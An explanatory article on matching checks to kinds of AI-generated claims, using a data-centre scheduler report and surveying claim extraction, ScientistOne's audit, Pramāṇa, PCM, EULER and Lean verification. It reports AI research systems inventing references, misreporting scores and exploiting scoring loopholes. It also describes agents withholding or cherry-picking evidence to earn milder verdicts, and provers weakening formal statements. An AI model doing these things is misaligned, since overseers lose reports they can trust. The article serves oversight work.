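# Matching verification methods to claim types when overseeing AI systems

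## What kinds of claims AI systems make and what would settle each

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which people, sometimes with technical support, monitor a system's operation and output and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Much of that output consists of statements. Systems built on large language models write proofs, forecast the results of experiments and report on work they have done. People then publish papers, spend money or change machine settings based on those statements.

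There is now far more of this material than people can read. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one public repository. About 42% of the main results came with a version that a computer can check line by line, and the rest came only as text. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out that human referees could not get through such a release in a reasonable time, and they expect software to do most of whatever checking happens.

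A claim is a statement by an AI system that can be true or false and on which someone may act. In *Using machine learning to verify scientific claims*, an essay on automated fact-checking, Wang requires a claim to be verifiable and not an opinion. Wang adds that some definitions also require a claim to concern a single aspect of its subject and to make sense without the surrounding text. Reports are seldom written as separate claims of this kind, so dividing them up is a task of its own.

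Take an invented case. An AI system has written a job-scheduling program for a data centre, that is, a program that decides which machine runs which computing job and when. Its report to the operators contains four claims:

- (M) The program's total running time is never more than twice the shortest possible.
- (P) The program will cut mean waiting time by at least 10% in next month's trial, with probability 80%.
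- (F) Last week's trial covered 400 machines and cut waiting by 12%.
- (X) The nightly jobs will therefore never miss their nine-hour deadline.

Total running time is the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last. Waiting time is how long a job sits in the queue before it starts.

### Checks and their errors

A check is any procedure that takes a claim and returns one of three verdicts: accepted, rejected or unresolved. The "unresolved" verdict is needed because, according to *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), systems that can only answer "support" or "refute" risk misclassifying claims when the evidence is incomplete or in conflict. The burden of proof is on the claim, so it starts out as not accepted, but failing to confirm it does not show that it is false.

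A small experiment by Eigner and colleagues produced all three verdicts. They tested the statement that the largest value of *xe*<sup>−*x*</sup>, for *x* from zero upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the statement is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. They tested each reading separately. The algebra system Wolfram Language and the proof checker Lean both refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB, a program for numerical and symbolic computation, found the value 1/*e* at the only candidate point but could not show that no other *x* gives a larger value, so it could not decide either reading.

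The same case shows that a claim can differ from what a tool checks. Eigner and colleagues use "artefact" for the formal theorem, script or simulation that the tool runs. The tool's result applies to the artefact, which may not match what the author meant. In this example, only the author could say which reading of 0.37 was intended.

A check can pass a false claim (a false acceptance) or reject a true one (a false rejection). If the operators' check wrongly passes F, they may roll out a scheduler that doesn't help them, and if it wrongly rejects F, they throw away one that works. Both error rates should be read alongside the share of claims left unresolved, because a check that always answers "unresolved" makes neither error but is useless.

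An oversight pipeline is the sequence of steps people or software use to examine an AI system's output before anyone trusts, rewards or acts on it. Routing means sending each claim to a check chosen according to its type. Misrouting means sending a claim to a check that cannot settle it.

### What makes each kind of claim true

The oldest distinction in this classification comes from Hume's *An Enquiry concerning the Human Understanding*, which divides the objects of human enquiry into "Relations of Ideas" and "Matters of Fact". Hume counted geometry, algebra and arithmetic among the relations of ideas. Claims of this kind are true if they follow by deduction from axioms and stated assumptions.

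M is such a claim, and it has a short proof. Suppose that the program hands the next job in the queue to whichever machine comes free, that the machines are identical, that no job can run on two machines at once, and that every job is ready at the start. Call the shortest possible total running time *T*. Suppose the last job to finish starts at time *s* and runs for a time *p*. Every machine was busy until *s*, since otherwise this job would have started sooner. With *m* machines, the jobs therefore contain at least *m* × *s* of work, which no schedule can complete in less than *s*. So *s* is at most *T*. No schedule can finish faster than its longest job, so *p* is also at most *T*. The program finishes at *s* + *p*, which is at most 2*T*.

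The argument covers every possible list of jobs, which no number of trial runs could do, and a reader can follow it without running a machine. But the proof assumes that the machines are identical, so it no longer applies if some are slower than others, and it cannot show whether the real machines meet that assumption. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly says that an AI mathematician can prove that a conclusion follows from a specified mathematical model, while beliefs about the physical world need observation and experiment. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes physics, chemistry and biology as settings where formal deduction usually cannot settle scientific validity on its own.

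F is a claim about the world. Whether it is true depends on how many machines took part last week and how long jobs waited with and without the new program. The figure of 400 can't be deduced from axioms, so someone has to observe it or have recorded it.

P concerns the same quantity as F, waiting time in a trial, and differs mainly in its date. Both are matters of fact in Hume's division, but the difference in date has bothered logicians since Aristotle asked whether "Tomorrow there will be a sea-battle" is already true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, a statement about the present or past is true if it corresponds with reality, but if the future is open, there is no settled reality for a prediction to correspond with. Some logicians conclude that no such prediction is true yet, while others look for a theory on which it can be. An operator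 doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view nobody can look up the result of next month's trial today, and P becomes an ordinary question of fact once the trial is over.

One trial is not enough to test the 80% figure in P. If waiting time falls by only 4%, the trial settles that the event P describes did not happen. But a forecaster who says 80% expects to miss one time in five, so a single miss does not show that 80% was the wrong figure. Only a run of forecasts can show whether the probabilities are accurate.

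A persuasive argument for a prediction doesn't settle whether the prediction is right. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built forecasting questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. On advances later than its training data, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, picked the right technical route from a list of options 79% of the time. When asked whether a given advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. A reviewer who graded the model on how well it understood the science would have trusted its yes-or-no forecasts far too much.

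No proof, outcome or log can settle a judgement of value, importance or novelty on its own. The AI system would be making such a judgement if it said that its scheduler is an important advance, or that it shares the machines fairly between departments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, gives an example from mathematics. Programs such as TxGraffiti propose inequalities, and a computer can search a table of known objects for counterexamples with very little computation. But a person still has to judge whether an inequality is interesting or new, and the survey reports that machine judgements of interestingness diverge from human ones. Novelty is arguably a borderline case, because finding an earlier publication refutes it outright, although failing to find one proves little. By Wang's standard, some of these statements are opinions rather than claims.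 People still act on them, so a pipeline needs a category for them.

Several existing systems route claims, but they sort them on other principles. The verifier in *ScientistOne* (2026), an AI system for autonomous research, compares a number with the experiment log line the writer cited. For a citation, it looks up the reference and uses a language model to check whether the abstract supports the sentence. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) sorts statements about contracts into numeric, temporal, obligation and factual ones. A liability cap of $5,000,000 has one number to compare with the contract, while a duty to indemnify has exceptions and dates that a summary must preserve. *Pramana* (2026), a protocol for networks of AI agents, distinguishes measurements, inferences, analogies and citations. Most of these categories are kinds of reported fact, because the evidence is already in a log, a contract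 or a cited source.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) sorts claims by where the AI system got them, which can be very different from sorting them by what makes them true. For example, suppose an agent claims that interest rates are expected to rise, according to Reuters. Basu's system treats this as testimony and checks that the agent really fetched a Reuters page. Passing that check is not evidence that rates will rise, so an investor who wants to know whether they will needs a check on the forecast.

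### Four means of checking

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write a proof as code, so that a computer can check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Asterisk's *Automating Math* gives Lean, Coq and Isabelle as examples. Forecast scoring compares stated probabilities with what later happened. Checking against sensors and records means comparing a claim with a measurement, log or document. In human review, a person with relevant knowledge reads the claim and the case for it, then judges the claim.

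| Means of checking | Usual target | Evidence it needs | How soon it answers | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Mathematical claims (M) | A formal statement and a complete formal proof | Seconds to hours, once the proof exists | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
| Forecast scoring | Predictions (P) | A dated event, a rule fixed beforehand for deciding whether it happened, and the outcome | After the event; for P, when next month's trial ends | The event happened; over many forecasts, the probabilities were about right |
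| Sensors and records | Reported facts (F) | A log, measurement or document that the AI system did not write | In Basu's system, under 15 milliseconds against a tool log and 200–500 to fetch a source again; longer for a new measurement | The claim agrees with the record |
| Human review | Judgements of value, importance or novelty | A competent person with time and access to the material | Minutes to months | That person found the claim acceptable |

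Each entry in the last column covers less than the word "verified" suggests. The largest test of a proof assistant so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture bearing on how the prime numbers are distributed, in 17 million lines of Lean code. The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one independent checker went through the whole exported proof in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another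 took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64.

A computer can therefore check in minutes that a claim of this size follows from the axioms, and the result is about as certain as any result can be. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks do not explain the proof, whose written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages by Alpöge's account. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted research in information theory, warns that a formally verified result does not support claims made only in the accompanying text. This applies to the scheduling report, where a Lean proof of M would appear in the same document as F and X but would not support F.

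Records and reviewers also have limits. If the clocks used to record last week's waiting times ran slow, F could match the log perfectly and still be wrong. Gaube and colleagues observe that human overseers miss inaccurate outputs and sometimes add their own errors and biases, and a badly designed oversight arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

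### The question for the data centre

Should the operators send M, P, F and X to different checks? They could send M to a proof assistant, wait until the trial is over to check P, compare F with the trial's logs and have their own staff check whatever is left. Or they could give the whole report to one capable reviewer, human or AI, and ask which parts to believe. Sorting the claims takes effort and can go wrong, but a single reviewer may be weak where a specialised check is strong.

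The choice is harder for X. Like M, it contains the word "never". Like P, it is about future nights, and like F, it depends on the machines and jobs this data centre actually has. Its "therefore" adds the claim that the deadline follows from the rest of the report. None of the first three rows of the table fits X as it stands, and X is probably the claim the operators care about most.

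## Splitting a report into claims and labelling them

An AI system is unlikely to hand the operators M, P, F and X as a lettered list. Its report would read more like this:

> The new scheduler is elegant, and its total running time is never more than twice the shortest possible. Last week's trial covered 400 machines and cut waiting by 12%, and we expect a cut of at least 10% next month (80% probability). The nightly jobs will therefore never miss their nine-hour deadline.

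Before checking a report, someone has to extract its claims, restore the context each one needs, split the compound ones and give each a type. They then attach the evidence that the type requires and record a verdict. Language models now do much of this work. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to repair later because the check runs on the wrong claim.

### Extracting claims and restoring their context

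*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research system that uses a language model for the first three steps. Claimify works through a text one sentence at a time, with the neighbouring sentences as context. It first removes anything unverifiable, such as the word "elegant". It then looks for ambiguous words or grammar. If readers would probably agree on one reading, it rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. Otherwise, it sets the sentence aside. With each of the three language models tested, it set aside at most 5.4% of sentences. Finally, it writes out each remaining claim in full, usually with square brackets around anything it inferred from the context.

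Setting a sentence aside is safer than guessing what it means. But the operators should see a list of the sentences set aside, since otherwise a vague enough sentence goes unchecked.

Metropolitansky and Larson judge extracted claims by three tests:

- **Entailment.** If the original text is true, the extracted claim must be true as well. The scheduling report gives a 10% cut a probability of 80%. An extractor that writes "the program will cut waiting by at least 10%" has dropped the probability and produced a stronger claim, so it fails.
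- **Coverage.** The claims should include everything in the text that someone could verify and leave out the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson count this piece by piece. Their example is a sentence saying that the iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes. An extractor that returns "numerous stars and stripes" has noticed that the sentence contains a fact but has lost both numbers.
- **Context.** A claim taken out of its text should keep its meaning. Suppose a podcast about electric cars mentions John Smith's support for government regulations. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might find him opposing regulation of healthcare and call the claim false.

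People disagree about whether a claim has enough context, so Metropolitansky and Larson test whether the missing context affects fact-checking. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions and compare the verdicts. Missing context matters if the verdicts differ, or if both versions pass but the evidence found for the original doesn't support the fuller version.

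Researchers tested Claimify on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The source text entailed 99% of the claims it extracted. It correctly included or left out 88% of the pieces of information, compared with 77% for the next best method. Roughly one claim in five lost context that changed its verdict or the evidence behind it, and the rate for the three rival methods was only one or two percentage points higher. GPT-4o did most of the grading, and the researchers agreed with it on 75 of the 80 entailment judgements they checked by hand.

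This problem can affect F. "Waiting fell by 12%" leaves out the week, the queue and the baseline, though it reads like a complete claim. A log search could therefore return a correct figure for the wrong week.

Claimify also defines a claim too narrowly for the data centre case, as a statement that empirical evidence can settle. M needs a proof and P depends on an outcome that doesn't exist yet, so a filter that applied this definition strictly could discard both at the first step.

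### How far to split

F contains two statements, one about the number of machines and one about waiting time, and checking them takes different records. A rule based on grammar can miss this. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) flags a claim as compound if, for example, "and" joins two clauses that each have their own subject and verb. Read literally, this rule does not flag F, because "covered" and "cut" share the subject "trial".

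Splitting by meaning has the opposite problem, with no obvious place to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It divides into one claim for each state, but someone could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

Splitting can also lose information. When Tran and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, split news text, it kept about 83% of the names, dates and numbers. That rose to 88% after a repair stage that could give the model feedback on what was missing. As a further safeguard, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes using the parts to organise the evidence, but accepting the evidence only if it supports the full claim.

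Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether splitting leads to better verdicts on 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during five news events. They split the rumours into 1,169 parts. Three doctoral students labelled each part true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false, except those that nobody had verified.

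The researchers varied the model's input. Their main measure was macro-F1, which averages performance on true and false claims so that the more common class doesn't dominate. A perfect score is 1.

| What the model saw | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct labels, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
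| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with labels predicted by Qwen3-14B, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with labels predicted by Qwen3-14B, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.434 |

Splitting clearly helped only when the model received both the right evidence and the right label for each part, and no working pipeline starts with the right labels. With predicted labels and matched evidence, the gain over the unsplit claim was about the size of the variation between runs. With predicted labels and unmatched evidence, splitting made the results much worse. Akhter and colleagues also tested splitting on two other collections of claims, where they used no labels and repeated all the evidence after each part. The score fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on one and barely changed on the other, which covered COVID-19.

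In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) found a benefit from moderate splitting. They trained a small language model to split text to suit the model doing the checking. Across six test settings, their model produced about 8 parts per text and reached a macro-F1 of 71.75 out of 100. A method that produced about 23 parts scored 65.51, and one that produced 1.66 scored 65.91. The method with 1.66 parts also used a different checking model, so its lower score may not be due to splitting alone.

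Their results on long Copilot answers suggest why splitting can help. The method that hardly split the answers recognised 94% of the supported ones but only 8% of the unsupported ones. The trained splitter recognised 61% of the supported answers and 50% of the unsupported ones. An unsupported answer usually contains many true statements, and a checker that judges it as a whole can easily miss the false one.

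Splitting a text into too many parts causes a different error, the rejection of true texts. For short texts, Magomere and colleagues accepted a text only if every part passed. On single sentences, the trained splitter made about 2 parts and the heaviest splitter about 11. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true parts, independently of one another, a true sentence split into 2 parts fails about 4% of the time, and one split into 11 fails about 20% of the time.

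For the data centre, these results support splitting a claim only when its parts need different evidence and someone can attach the right evidence to each part. F meets both conditions because the machine list and the queue log are separate records.

### Types and evidence in ScientistOne

*ScientistOne*, which Google researchers described in May 2026, assigns types to claims throughout a research project. The system reads the literature, writes and tests code, and then writes a paper. As it drafts the paper, it tags claims with their sources, such as a line in the experiment log. It recognises four types:

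- **Citation claims**, such as "Smith et al. showed X". The cited work must exist and must agree with the way the paper describes it. The verifier tests the agreement only against the work's abstract.
- **Numerical claims**, such as "achieves 87.3% on Prism". The number must come from a recorded output. The verifier looks at the cited log line and up to three lines on either side, converts units where necessary and allows a difference of 5%.
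- **Methodological claims**, such as "we use a 3-layer MLP", a simple neural network. The description must match the code. The verifier looks for substantial overlap between the wording of the claim and the cited part of the experiment log.
- **Conclusion claims**, such as "outperforms baseline by 5%". The conclusion must follow from other claims by reasoning that someone can verify. The verifier has no rule for this type, and the researchers list it among the problems still open.

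The verifier drops any claim without a source. A language model then rewrites claims that don't match their evidence and removes unsupported ones.

These rules differ a lot in strength. The numerical rule would catch an invented figure for F, although its tolerance would let "12%" pass when the logged value is 11.5%. The methodological rule is weaker, because a method can appear in the log without being used in the final code. One ScientistOne paper described a solver guided by a language model, but the submitted code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. X would count as a conclusion claim, so the verifier would have no rule for it.

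The numerical check also produced some labelling errors. Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched their log lines. Most of the other 12 weren't experimental results. For instance, the extractor had taken the "80" in "80GB GPU" for a measurement and read the subscript *k*−1 as the number −1. The researchers checked the 12 by hand and found at most four real mismatches.

### The audit of 75 papers

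The same team audited 15 papers from each of five research systems, including its own. All five used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro and worked on the same five computing problems. One problem, similar to the data centre's, was to schedule database transactions so that the last one finishes as early as possible.

The audit applied four checks. It re-ran each paper's code and compared the score with the one reported. It looked up every reference in scholarly databases. It used language models to judge whether the code broke the rules of the task, for example by hard-coding answers, and whether the method section described what the code did.

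| System | Reported score reproduced | Papers breaking task rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

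The first column covers only 12 papers per system because the score on one problem depended on hardware speed. Among the four rival systems, up to 21% of references were invented, reported scores were reproducible in as few as 42% of papers, and the method matched the code in 20% to 80% of papers.

The systems made different kinds of errors. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores were reproducible, but a fifth of its references didn't exist. Sakana's references all existed, but in four papers the writing model had reported a score from a different version of the program. One AutoResearchClaw paper on transaction scheduling reported a score within about 3% of the reproduced one but described an algorithm that its code didn't contain, so a reader who compared only the numbers would have found little wrong. These differences are a good reason to check numbers, references and methods separately.

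The audit doesn't show that routing beats a uniform check, because the team never compared the two. They would have had to give a single reviewer the same papers, code and logs and count how many of the failures that reviewer found. ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer, rated all 75 papers and accepted 6 of ScientistOne's 15 and at most 2 from any rival, but the team didn't score its ratings against the audit's list of failures.

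Factors other than routing could also explain ScientistOne's lead. ScientistOne takes its references from a scholarly database. Sakana's system also retrieves its references, and neither system invented any. The researchers who designed ScientistOne also wrote the standard the audit is based on. They advise leaving Sakana's system out of comparisons on task rules and on method because it was poorly suited to these tasks.

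*ScientistOne* gives no estimate of how many failures the audit missed. People confirmed every failure that the first three checks flagged, but nobody systematically searched the papers that passed. At least two of those should have failed, because DeepScientist and ScientistOne each submitted code that exploited a loophole in one task's scoring. The audit counted both papers as clean because too few of its five language-model judges objected. The reference check is also shallow, since a real paper passes even if it doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

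### Three other ways of typing claims

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, sorts claims by what they rest on. A measurement rests on a record, an inference on earlier claims, an analogy on a similar known case, and a citation on a source. To check a claim, the verifier fetches the record or source again, reruns the inference, or recalculates the similarity. For measurements and citations, anyone who repeats the check on the same source gets the same answer. For inferences and analogies, this holds only if the tool is deterministic, as a theorem prover is, because a commercial language model may answer differently the second time. The protocol checks the record of a decision rather than the decision itself, so it can confirm, for example, that a laboratory value matches the patient's file, but not that the diagnosis is correct.

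Proof-Carrying Messages (*PCM*; Ghosh, 2026), a protocol for AI agents that send each other requests, is much narrower. It has four claim types: a set of tests passed, a named person approved an action, a program reached a network host, or an agent wrote a file. The evidence comes from a log that the agent cannot write to. Proving that tests passed, for instance, requires the log to show that a trusted service ran exactly the stated command and that the command succeeded.

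*EULER* (Ren, 2026) describes a multi-agent system for open mathematical conjectures, so it deals only with mathematical claims. A proposed claim must pass six gates before the system records it as an established result. The gates check the exact version of the statement, its scope, the results it depends on, its evidence, whether a formal version means the same as the original, and whether partial results add up to the whole.

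The type of claim determines which gates apply. A finite counterexample may pass once a program has reproduced it and someone has checked its assumptions. A general theorem usually needs independent review by mathematicians as well. EULER also keeps separate entries for machine checking, meaning, independent review and composition instead of a single "verified" label, so a reader can see when a proof has passed Lean but nobody has confirmed that it proves the right statement.

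Applied to the scheduling report, the four schemes would sort the claims roughly as follows.

| Scheme | M | P | F | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | No type | No type | Numerical | Conclusion, with no rule |
| Pramāṇa | Inference | Inference | Measurement | Inference |
| PCM | No type | No type | No type | No type |
| EULER | General theorem | No type | No type | No type |

None of these schemes has a type for predictions. Pramāṇa's verifier could replay the reasoning behind P, but good reasoning is weak evidence for a forecast, as Wu and colleagues found with GPT-5.4. PCM also lacks a type for F, though it could show that an agent wrote a particular results file. The data centre can borrow rules for reported facts and mathematics from them, but it has to add a type for predictions and decide what to do with X.

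### Unresolved verdicts and missing evidence

Pramāṇa's three verdicts are verified, rejected and unverifiable, and PCM's are proven, failed and unproven. EULER's results show how often a pipeline may need the third verdict. Ren tested EULER on 120 recent conjectures. It proved 10, refuted 3, obtained partial or conditional results on 45 and left 59 unresolved. It drew wrong conclusions on the other 3, which reviewers rejected.

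The third verdict may also limit the damage from a weak checker. Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with a smaller model trained for the task. The smaller model was clearly worse at labelling parts of claims, with a macro-F1 of 0.46 against 0.57, but it answered "unverified" more than twice as often. When each part came with its own evidence, the final verdicts were almost equally good, at 0.584 and 0.596. Akhter and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's caution, but the evidence is weak because that model's results varied widely between runs. Its caution also meant that it caught only 4% of the false parts, against 31% for Qwen.

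An unresolved verdict creates a new problem if it carries a smaller penalty than a rejection. Someone making a weak claim can then do better by leaving out the evidence, and an AI system trained on such verdicts could learn to do the same. Pramāṇa's current version has a gap of this kind. If an analogy includes a similarity score, the verifier recalculates it and can reject the claim. If it doesn't include a score, the claim passes as long as the calculation produces any number. Kadaboina says regulated users should insist on a score.

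PCM's rules address the problem. Its verifier first checks whether a claim could be valid in principle, then whether it comes with evidence. For example, the command `pytest || true` reports success whether or not the tests pass. A claim that tests passed under this command fails with or without evidence, so an agent can't improve the verdict by withholding evidence. Similarly, an agent that cites a person's approval must include the records showing what the person approved. If it leaves them out, the claim fails, because the agent could have included them.

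This closes only part of the gap. Suppose an agent ran a proper test command and the tests failed. If it sends the log entry, the verdict is "failed", but if it sends nothing, the verdict is the milder "unproven". Ghosh offers a strict mode in which the receiver rejects any message that lacks proof of a required claim.

An agent can also send only the favourable part of the evidence. In a benchmark with 712 false messages, PCM rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and fully accepted 10. In all 10, the tests had passed but then failed after the code changed, and the sender cited only the earlier pass.

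The operators can avoid most of this by fetching the evidence themselves. For F, they can take the whole week's log from their own system instead of relying on trial logs chosen by the AI system, which could leave out the bad days. If only the AI system has the evidence, the operators can refuse to act on the claim until they receive it.

### The scheduling report, labelled

With context restored and F split in two, the report gives five claims. Square brackets mark what the labeller had to infer.

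| Claim | Type | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|---|
| M: For every list of jobs [all ready at the start, on identical machines], total running time is at most twice the shortest possible | Mathematical | A formal statement and a proof |
| P: In next month's trial, mean waiting time will be at least 10% lower [than under the old program], with probability 80% | Prediction | A rule for calculating the cut, fixed now, and the trial's result when it ends |
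| F1: Last week's trial ran on 400 machines | Reported fact | The data centre's own record of which machines took part |
| F2: In that trial, mean waiting time was 12% lower [than in the week before, under the old program] | Reported fact | Complete queue logs for both weeks |
| X: The nightly jobs will never miss their nine-hour deadline | Mixed | Not yet clear, because X doesn't split cleanly |

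Every claim starts as unresolved, and P stays unresolved until the trial ends. The operators should confirm the bracketed parts before any check runs. If the 12% in F2 compares last week with the same week a year ago, the table lists the wrong logs. "Elegant" is a value judgement, so it goes to a human reviewer if anyone plans to act on it.

M is the easiest claim to mislabel. It is written in the present tense and is about running time, which the data centre measures every night, so a labeller could well label it a reported fact. The pipeline would then compare the running times from last week's seven nights with those of the best schedules a solver could find afterwards. If each night had hundreds of short jobs, all seven could easily take less than twice the shortest time, and M would pass the check.

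But M covers every possible list of jobs. Suppose some machines are ten times slower than others. On a quiet night with one long job and every machine idle, the program might give the job to a slow machine, and the total running time would be ten times the shortest possible. Tests on seven busy nights would not reveal this. To prove M in Lean, someone would have to write the assumption that all machines are identical into the formal statement, where an operator who knows the hardware could see that it is false.

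## Checking mathematical claims with proof assistants

M covers every possible list of jobs, so it needs a proof. Many mathematical claims don't need one, and if a check that takes less work can show whether a claim is true, a pipeline should use that check instead.

### Choosing the check

Direct computation is enough when a claim covers a limited number of cases. To check that the scheduler finishes one list of 40 jobs within ten hours, an operator can apply its rule to the list and read off the finishing time. Some general theorems also reduce to a finite search. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, gives the example of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to a finite set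 of configurations and had a computer check them.

Other claims come with a certificate, which is evidence that may be very hard to find but is easy to test. An AI system that reports that 8,051 is not prime can supply the factors 83 and 97, and anyone can multiply them. In September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, a number of about 270 digits from a public list of factoring challenges. The search ran on idle GPUs, but anyone can check the result without trusting Claude by multiplying the two factors on a laptop, which takes well under a second.

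A counterexample is a certificate that a general claim is false. For M, a counterexample would be a list of jobs and a schedule for them that is less than half as long as the program's.

A competent reader can follow the argument for M in a few minutes, but long proofs are much harder to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. According to Fukui, the referees reported after years of work that they were "99% certain" of the proof but could not check all the computations. Hales had meanwhile launched a project to write a fully formal proof. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), it took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines of code.

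AI systems now do most of the work of translating ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, which is called autoformalisation when an AI system does it. In August 2026, Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody will read all of that, so the proof's value depends on what Lean checks.

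### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of type "integer" in an ordinary programming language. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that something holds for every number *n* is a function that takes *n* and returns a proof for that *n*.

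The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks whether a proof is valid. It works out the type of the whole proof expression and compares it with the statement. If some step passes a proof of A to a function that requires a proof of C, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof.

People and AI systems rarely write these expressions out in full. They write short commands, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and another component of Lean expands the commands into the complete expression. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes this component as untrusted by design in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). If it makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the faulty expression it produces.

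Proofs also rest on axioms, and mathematics in Lean normally uses three. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, one allows a choice of an element from any non-empty type, and one treats objects declared equivalent as equal once they are grouped together. An author can add other axioms, including false ones, or leave the placeholder `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a statement without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof uses `sorry`, so a reviewer who runs it can easily find these gaps.

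Anyone who relies on Lean to check a proof trusts the axioms, the kernel's code, and the compiler and computer used to run it, and also trusts that the formal statement means what they think it means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean cannot determine whether a statement is the intended one.

### Four questions about a proof "checked in Lean"

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a guide to such claims on 12 November 2026. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions:

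1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof get past Lean's official kernel by exploiting a bug?

A pipeline can accept the claim if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes and the answer to the fourth is no. Software can do most of the work of answering the last three, but deciding the first, whether the formal and informal statements match, takes judgement.

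Buzzard illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. He gives a two-line Lean version that covers all natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. It still compiles, because a statement can be well formed without being true.

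Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement weaker but leaves it true is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of the weaker statement. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, gives an example. For all non-negative *a* and *b*, √(*ab*) is at most (*a* + *b*)/2. If an AI system requires *a* and *b* to be at least 1, it can prove the resulting theorem, which no longer covers pairs such as 0.5 and 3.

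Some statements are also very long once their definitions are included. In Buzzard's examples, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's definitions take up around 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

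Mickus and Petkevičius point out that once the proof assistant's kernel has accepted the whole proof, the reader only needs to check that the final statement and the definitions it uses mean what they are supposed to mean. The reader can skip the intermediate lemmas, because an odd or trivial one can't make the final theorem false.

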